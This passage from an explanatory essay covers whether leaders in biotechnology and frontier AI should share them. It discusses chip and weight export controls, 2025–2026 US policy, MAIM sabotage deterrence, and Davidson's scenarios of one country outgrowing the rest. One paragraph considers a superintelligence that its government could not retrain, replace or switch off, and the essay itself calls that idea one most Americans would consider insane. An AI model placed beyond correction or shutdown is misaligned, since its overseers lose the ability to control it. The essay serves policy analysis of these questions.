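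Owning a share in a plant does not guarantee access to its output, however. In the 1970s Iran lent France a billion dollars and acquired an indirect stake of about 10% in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment plant in France. After its 1979 revolution Iran stopped paying and cancelled its contract. When it later asked for its share of the uranium, France refused. Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Iran was partly responsible for the dispute, but the plant was on French soil, so France decided the outcome.

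If the plant is on the recipient's soil instead, the recipient can seize it. Putting it in a third country reduces both dangers if that country is reliable and can defend the plant. Joint ownership also gives more people a chance to learn the secrets, as Urenco's three partner countries found when A. Q. Khan took its designs.

### A package for the biotechnology case

The giver in the biotechnology case could combine these arrangements in four steps.

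| Step | What the recipient gets | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished vaccines and drugs, visiting doctors, diagnostic tests, advice on sewage, and a two-year reserve that an independent body holds | Nothing |
| 2 | Training for outbreak teams and inspectors, and factories that bottle vaccine from imported ingredients | The government agrees to let assessors visit every province |
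| 3 | Five jointly owned laboratories with mixed staff and locked equipment | The outbreak teams pass repeated unannounced drills |
| 4 | The know-how to run laboratories alone | Hospitals and vaccine factories could contain an accidental release |

The giver should offer the first two steps to the recipient's neighbours too. It could begin the first step immediately, because children who need vaccines this year cannot wait for the inspectors. The second step builds the defences that later laboratories would need, and teaches people to handle vaccines without teaching them to design germs.

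The third step is much harder to justify. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that infectious diseases kill 5 million of the recipient's 8 billion people each year, and that finished products prevent 4 million of those deaths. If the five laboratories prevented half of the remaining deaths by working on local diseases, they would save 5 million lives over ten years. Suppose also that mixed staff and locks reduce each laboratory's chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.02% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would then be about 1%, compared with 86% for 200 independent groups without these precautions.

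On these numbers, the laboratories would be expected to save more lives than they took only if a catastrophe killed fewer than about 500 million people, or 6% of the population. If a plague might kill half the population, the expected loss would be 40 million lives, eight times as many as the laboratories would save. In that case, the giver should stay at the second step until the recipient's defences could keep an outbreak much smaller, even though about a million people a year would still die of diseases that the imported products do not prevent.

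Staying at the second step makes less sense if the recipient will soon get the know-how from somebody else. It would then build its own laboratories, perhaps with no locks or foreign colleagues, and five shared laboratories might be safer even at a 1% risk. Sharing them would reduce the danger only if the recipient agreed not to build others, and inspectors would struggle to check whether it kept that promise.

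## Should the countries and companies that lead in AI share it?

Governments and companies are already making a choice like the one in the biotechnology case, because frontier AI may help people cure diseases and also cause them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls moving from biology to AI in 2014 because he expected AI to become the most effective way to speed up medical research. He now runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and warns that a model without good safeguards could help somebody build a biological weapon. American companies have the strongest models, Chinese companies are some months behind, and most other countries depend on one or the other.

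### What can a leader in AI share?

Developers train an AI model on huge amounts of data, using many thousands of specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anybody with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A developer can share the weights, or keep them and offer hosted access, which lets people use the model over the internet. It can also share some of the income it earns.

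| What the giver shares | What the recipient can do | What control the giver keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Train and run its own models | It can stop selling new ones, and could build in locks |
| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the model | None once the weights are public |
| Hosted access | Use the model on the giver's terms | It can watch for misuse, raise the price or switch the model off |
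| Income | Buy whatever it likes | It can stop paying |

A developer can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, though others can't learn from the weights how to train a better model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) accepts that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research. But users can remove a published model's safeguards, train it further on virology papers, and run it where the developer can't see. Later improvements may also make the model more dangerous than pre-release tests suggested. The paper calls for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

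A supplier keeps more control over chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could work out which country it is in by timing signals from known places, and shut down if a smuggler has moved it. It could also need regular permission from the supplier to keep running. Foreign customers might distrust such locks, as Pakistani officers distrusted American locks for nuclear weapons.

### American export policy since 2025

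The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. In January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion among chip specialists, that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

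That month the Biden administration announced its AI diffusion framework, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy fairly freely, most countries faced limits, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. The framework would also have restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights, unless the developer had already published them.

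Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said that the US framework of AI controls would keep the best AI from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia, the leading chip designer, which stood to lose sales, replied that the framework would squander America's lead, because America wins by sharing its technology.

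The Trump administration scrapped the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, calling it too burdensome, the research firm Kharon reported. It then began to promote exports through the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that approved packages can get faster licence reviews and help finding government finance. The government prefers proposals that could win a customer from a Chinese supplier. The Chinese newswire 财联社, in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), reported in November that the Commerce Department had chosen its first 33 packages.

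The administration also relaxed its policy towards China. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, having previously refused them by default. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough of the chips and that the buyer's security is sufficient, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

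In November 2026 the government tightened its controls on renting computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the new rule, which formally cancelled the diffusion framework, including its control on model weights. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips can run a leading model for many users, but are far too few to train one.

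The rule does not ban American chips from data centres in allied countries, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. But it requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks buyers are unusually likely to pass chips on. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals.

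### Who can switch off a model?

The American government showed in June 2026 how quickly a giver can withdraw hosted access. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The company believed the government had acted because somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped that the United States would not use this power. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, but Gomez was right that the United States would use it.

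Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5, including some that defend critical infrastructure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. By July the government had lifted the export controls on Fable 5 but not on Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*.

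Companies also choose to hold models back. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed training its next model by six weeks. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, still opposes a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

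Holding a model back may not delay others for long. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their models, so people an American company turns away may have to wait only about that long for a similar model. The wait could get longer, because China's commerce ministry has discussed export restrictions with the country's leading companies.

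Even nine months of exclusive access to the model could help defenders. If they used it to find and repair a fifth of the remaining dangerous flaws in their software each month, only about 13% would be left by the time attackers got an equivalent. This is a good argument for giving a model to hospitals and power companies first, but the approved list in June contained only American organisations. The delay would help much less against engineered germs, which have no such quick fix.

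### Nonproliferation and threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists, and rival great powers should stop each other from trying to dominate the world with it. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium to guard against terrorists. Governments would license every sale, inspect data centres to check that the chips were still there, and verify the disposal of old ones. AI companies would protect their weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but would not need to try to keep out the best foreign spies. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and excluding them would do the companies more harm than good. Hendrycks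 and colleagues also think theft by a rival superpower is less dangerous than publication, because terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon.

Great powers need a different restraint. Suppose a country fully automates AI research and makes a decade's progress in a year. If it keeps control of the resulting AI, it might dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying, then bribe insiders to spoil the training, hack the data centre's cooling or power, and finally fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They say they are describing a form of deterrence, not recommending attacks.

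MAIM doesn't require rivals to trust each other or negotiate a long treaty. If it worked, it could delay superintelligence until the rivals had agreed on inspections. Each side could also threaten the other, unlike Iraq, which could not have deterred Israel from bombing Osirak by threatening to bomb Israel's reactor. To prevent a wider war, Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack and to build large data centres far from cities.

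The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) doubts in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the threats would be believable. A country tempted to race ahead will be deterred only if it thinks that some rival takes superintelligence seriously, that the rival will act, and that the attack will either succeed or lead to total war. If it thinks each of these is 80% likely given the ones before it, it sees only about an even chance that anybody will stop it. North Korea gambled correctly that nobody would use enough force to prevent its bomb. Mowshowitz adds that a successful attack might gain only a few months.

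He also points out that it is much harder to tell when a country is about to build superintelligence than when it is about to build a bomb. Recent progress supports him. Anthropic's Claude models already write more than 80% of the new code in the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker, yet people still direct the research. If automation increases a little each month, a rival may never see an obvious moment to strike, or may strike at a harmless project. Inspections would help with both problems, but a country that expects an attack has good reason to keep inspectors out of its data centres.

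### Wide export, or access for allies first?

Supporters of wide export argue that other countries will get AI from somebody, so the United States should supply it. American companies would earn more money for research, and foreign engineers would build their systems around American chips and models. The United States was able to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme partly because Taiwan depended on American nuclear fuel, and it might gain similar influence over countries that depend on American AI.

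But a government that uses this influence too freely will lose it, because its customers will look for another supplier. Many of them now have a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model ready in case the United States withdraws access again. Export promotion can also achieve very little. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use its programme to pursue American aims abroad, not just to approve deals that companies would make anyway.

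Others want to share generously with allies and cautiously with everyone else. In *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, Ojha describes Amodei's proposal for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate access to chips, export controls and safety standards. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them from China, and to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on answers from someone else's model (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). American policy already favours allies to some extent. In August 2026 the State Department began a scheme to speed up AI-related trade with them (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

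Tiers can give countries a reason to adopt safeguards, if doing so earns them better access. They work badly if a country's tier depends mainly on friendship, because a poor country that guards its chips carefully may get no more access than a careless one. The November 2026 rule partly avoids this by taking into account who will finally use the computing power. But it exempts American companies from the new licences in the five countries it singles out, so a careful Malaysian company still faces more obstacles than an American one in Malaysia.

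### What could poorer countries receive?

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, compare ways to spread AI's benefits internationally. They find that supporters have different goals. Some want faster economic growth in poor countries, some want those countries to control their own technology, and some want to strengthen the giver's alliances.

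| What the giver shares | Examples | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Computing power, data, training for researchers | Recipients can build their own AI | Dangerous capabilities may spread, and progress at the frontier may slow |
| Access to finished AI | Lower prices in poor countries, export finance | Fairly easy to arrange | Misuse, and dependence on the supplier |
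| Financial proceeds | A share of large profits, a global fund that owns AI shares | Recipients choose what to buy | Hard to set up, and recipients may still have no say in how AI develops |

Sharing money is the option least likely to spread dangerous technology, but most countries would also need some access to AI. If AI companies made a trillion dollars a year in profit and split a tenth of it equally among the poorest billion people, each person would get $100 a year. That would matter a great deal to somebody who lives on $3 a day, but it would not give their country a hospital with an AI system that can read scans.

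Clare and colleagues also consider whether sharing might be unnecessary. Prices for hosted access are falling, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. Markets may spread ordinary AI quite well, but they will be slower to reach villages without reliable electricity or speakers of languages with few paying customers. Clare and colleagues think sharing defensive AI probably has fewer risks than most other forms of sharing. Systems that detect new epidemics, for example, would also protect the giver.

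### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

If the leading country does not share its AI, it might come to dominate the world without going to war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson explains how one country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output. He calls his conclusions tentative.

If two countries both grow at 3% a year, the larger one gets further ahead in dollars, but their shares of total output stay the same. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do practically all human work. A country could then use its output to make more AI and robot workers, who would produce enough to make still more. Its growth rate would rise as its economy got larger, so a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one.

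He illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. Suppose one group of trading partners starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. If *k* is 0.001, the larger group initially grows at 6% a year and the smaller one at 4%.

| Years | Output of the larger group | Output of everyone else | Larger group's share |
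|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99.2% |

Everyone else is three times as rich by the end of this example, so a country can lose nearly all its relative power while its people become better off. But in the last row the larger group's output would double again in 12 days, and the formula soon makes it infinite, which is impossible, so growth has to slow down at some point. If it stopped in year 15, the larger group would have 86% of world output, and the others might later catch up. Davidson thinks output could eventually double within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

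A country also needs more than half of world output to start with, because the others could trade among themselves and grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter, though together with its allies it already produces more than half. Davidson suggests that AI could raise the American share to about 70%, based on a comparison with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share grew eightfold. A share that is already 25% can't grow that much, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%.

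No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on firms in several countries. Davidson replies that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everybody's output to a third, but the leader would still have more than half of the total. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

He finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Others can copy what the leader has to invent. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods, and anyone who can buy a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American AI showed a German factory how to make better robots, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. But spying might get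 harder once AI systems had replaced the human researchers whom a foreign government could bribe.

Members of a dominant group might also fear that they would fall behind next. If 51 of 100 equal people could outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this fear would deter a group with a common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a split.

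A country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that took most of the rest while it was ahead could keep its advantage after everybody had the same technology. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of the world economy could take much more than 60% of these resources.

He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a group of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries is more likely to make that effort than the United States acting alone, though a small group that had seized power in the United States might also try.

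One company could do the same in theory. If it had $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, and they doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But if they doubled only once a year, it would have less than $2 trillion worth by then.

Davidson's argument makes refusing to share look much less cautious. The same export ban could keep dangerous AI from terrorists and make everyone else permanently weak, and other countries could not easily tell which the leader intended. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposed slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A leader that only wants safety could answer this suspicion by sharing income and hosted access to its AI while keeping the weights secret.

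### What can the weaker side do?

Davidson also looks at the choice from the side of countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. In a newsletter for Forethought, he assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence under American law, and asks how friendly but weaker countries could avoid being at their mercy. He doesn't think they could catch up by building frontier AI themselves.

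The United States needs other countries' chips, chipmaking machines and diplomatic support to stay ahead of China, which gives those countries bargaining power. Davidson wants them to use it while it lasts, by demanding frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres, buy shares in AI companies, and use so much AI that cutting them off would cost the companies a lot of money. Most of the value of AI may come from combining it with factories and skilled people, and these countries already have many of both.

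The plan depends on a threat to supply China if the United States refuses. Davidson admits the threat is far outside what their governments would now consider. It is also risky, because China may restrict its own best models and the United States might treat a country that supplied its rival as an enemy.

He also raises the commitment problem. The United States could promise access in exchange for chips and break the promise once it no longer needed them. He suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise. The switches would make the promise easier to believe, but a false alarm or a hacker could destroy data centres that hospitals rely on.

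If weaker countries fall behind anyway, Davidson's second stage is to ensure that American superintelligence refuses to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. This would work only if the American government could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI. The United States would therefore have to give an AI permanent power over the American armed forces, which most Americans would probably consider insane. Other countries would also find it very hard to check that no group of people or machines could overpower the AI. Davidson expects any such handover to be gradual, and wants weaker countries to begin by asking how the American government instructs its military AI.

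Davidson, who lives in Britain, acknowledges that he is not impartial. He thinks several strong democracies would be safer than one, because a political disaster in the United States would not then be a disaster for everyone. But a larger number of powerful countries could make war more likely and biological weapons harder to control. Weaker countries therefore have good reason to ask for hosted access and a say in safety rules, but much less reason to demand the weights of a model that could design a plague.

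### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

People who want to restrict AI often compare it to nuclear technology. The comparison fits the chips that train AI much better than it fits a finished model.

| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A stolen design still needs rare material | Stolen weights are a finished model |
| Detection | Large plants that handle measurable material | Large data centres for training, but far fewer chips to run a model |
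| Civilian value | Mainly electricity, plus medicine and research | Useful in almost every kind of work |
| Holders | Nine states have weapons | A few companies lead, but anybody can download open models |
| Defence | Weapons protect mainly by threatening retaliation | Models can also find and repair weaknesses |

Like enriched uranium, chips are physical, scarce and very hard to make. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Controlling chips can therefore slow a country that wants to train its own frontier model. But it does little to stop someone who has stolen the weights of a smaller but still dangerous model, because the thief needs only enough chips to run it.

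Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training an AI to design weapons or recommending videos. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can measure uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might examine a company's code and report only whether it was breaking an agreement. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and nobody has shown that rival governments would.

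Withholding AI does more harm than withholding nuclear power, because AI has more civilian value. A country without nuclear power can burn gas or build wind farms, but more than a billion people already use AI, and a country without it might fall behind in medicine, farming and science all at once. AI's civilian value also gives its suppliers more influence than sellers of reactors have. But suppliers can't separate civilian from military AI as clearly as they can separate reactor fuel from bomb material, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software to repair them can also find flaws to exploit.

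Model weights are easy to publish, so the unilateralist's curse is a serious danger, and it grows with the number of holders. But unlike a bomb, a model can help a hospital protect its computers, which is a reason to share AI more widely. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. If they are right, allowing wide access to programming help but not to expert help with biological viruses would make more sense than applying one rule to every use.

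People draw different lessons from the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Hendrycks and colleagues think it called for too much control, and prefer something closer to the IAEA, which inspects national programmes without owning them. Supporters of a single international AI project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, see more merit in shared ownership. The plan's failure also suggests that a rival won't accept limits if the leader gives up its advantage only later. China could raise the same objection if the United States asked it to slow down first.

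Some critics reject the nuclear comparison. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, more like electricity or the internet, and that trying to limit who has it would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences, for example by improving software security and disease monitoring. Their advice is useful even to people who expect much more powerful AI than they do, because defences still help after a model has leaked. But a country may need years to build good disease monitoring. If a model that could design a plague arrives sooner, keeping its weights secret could give the country some of that time.
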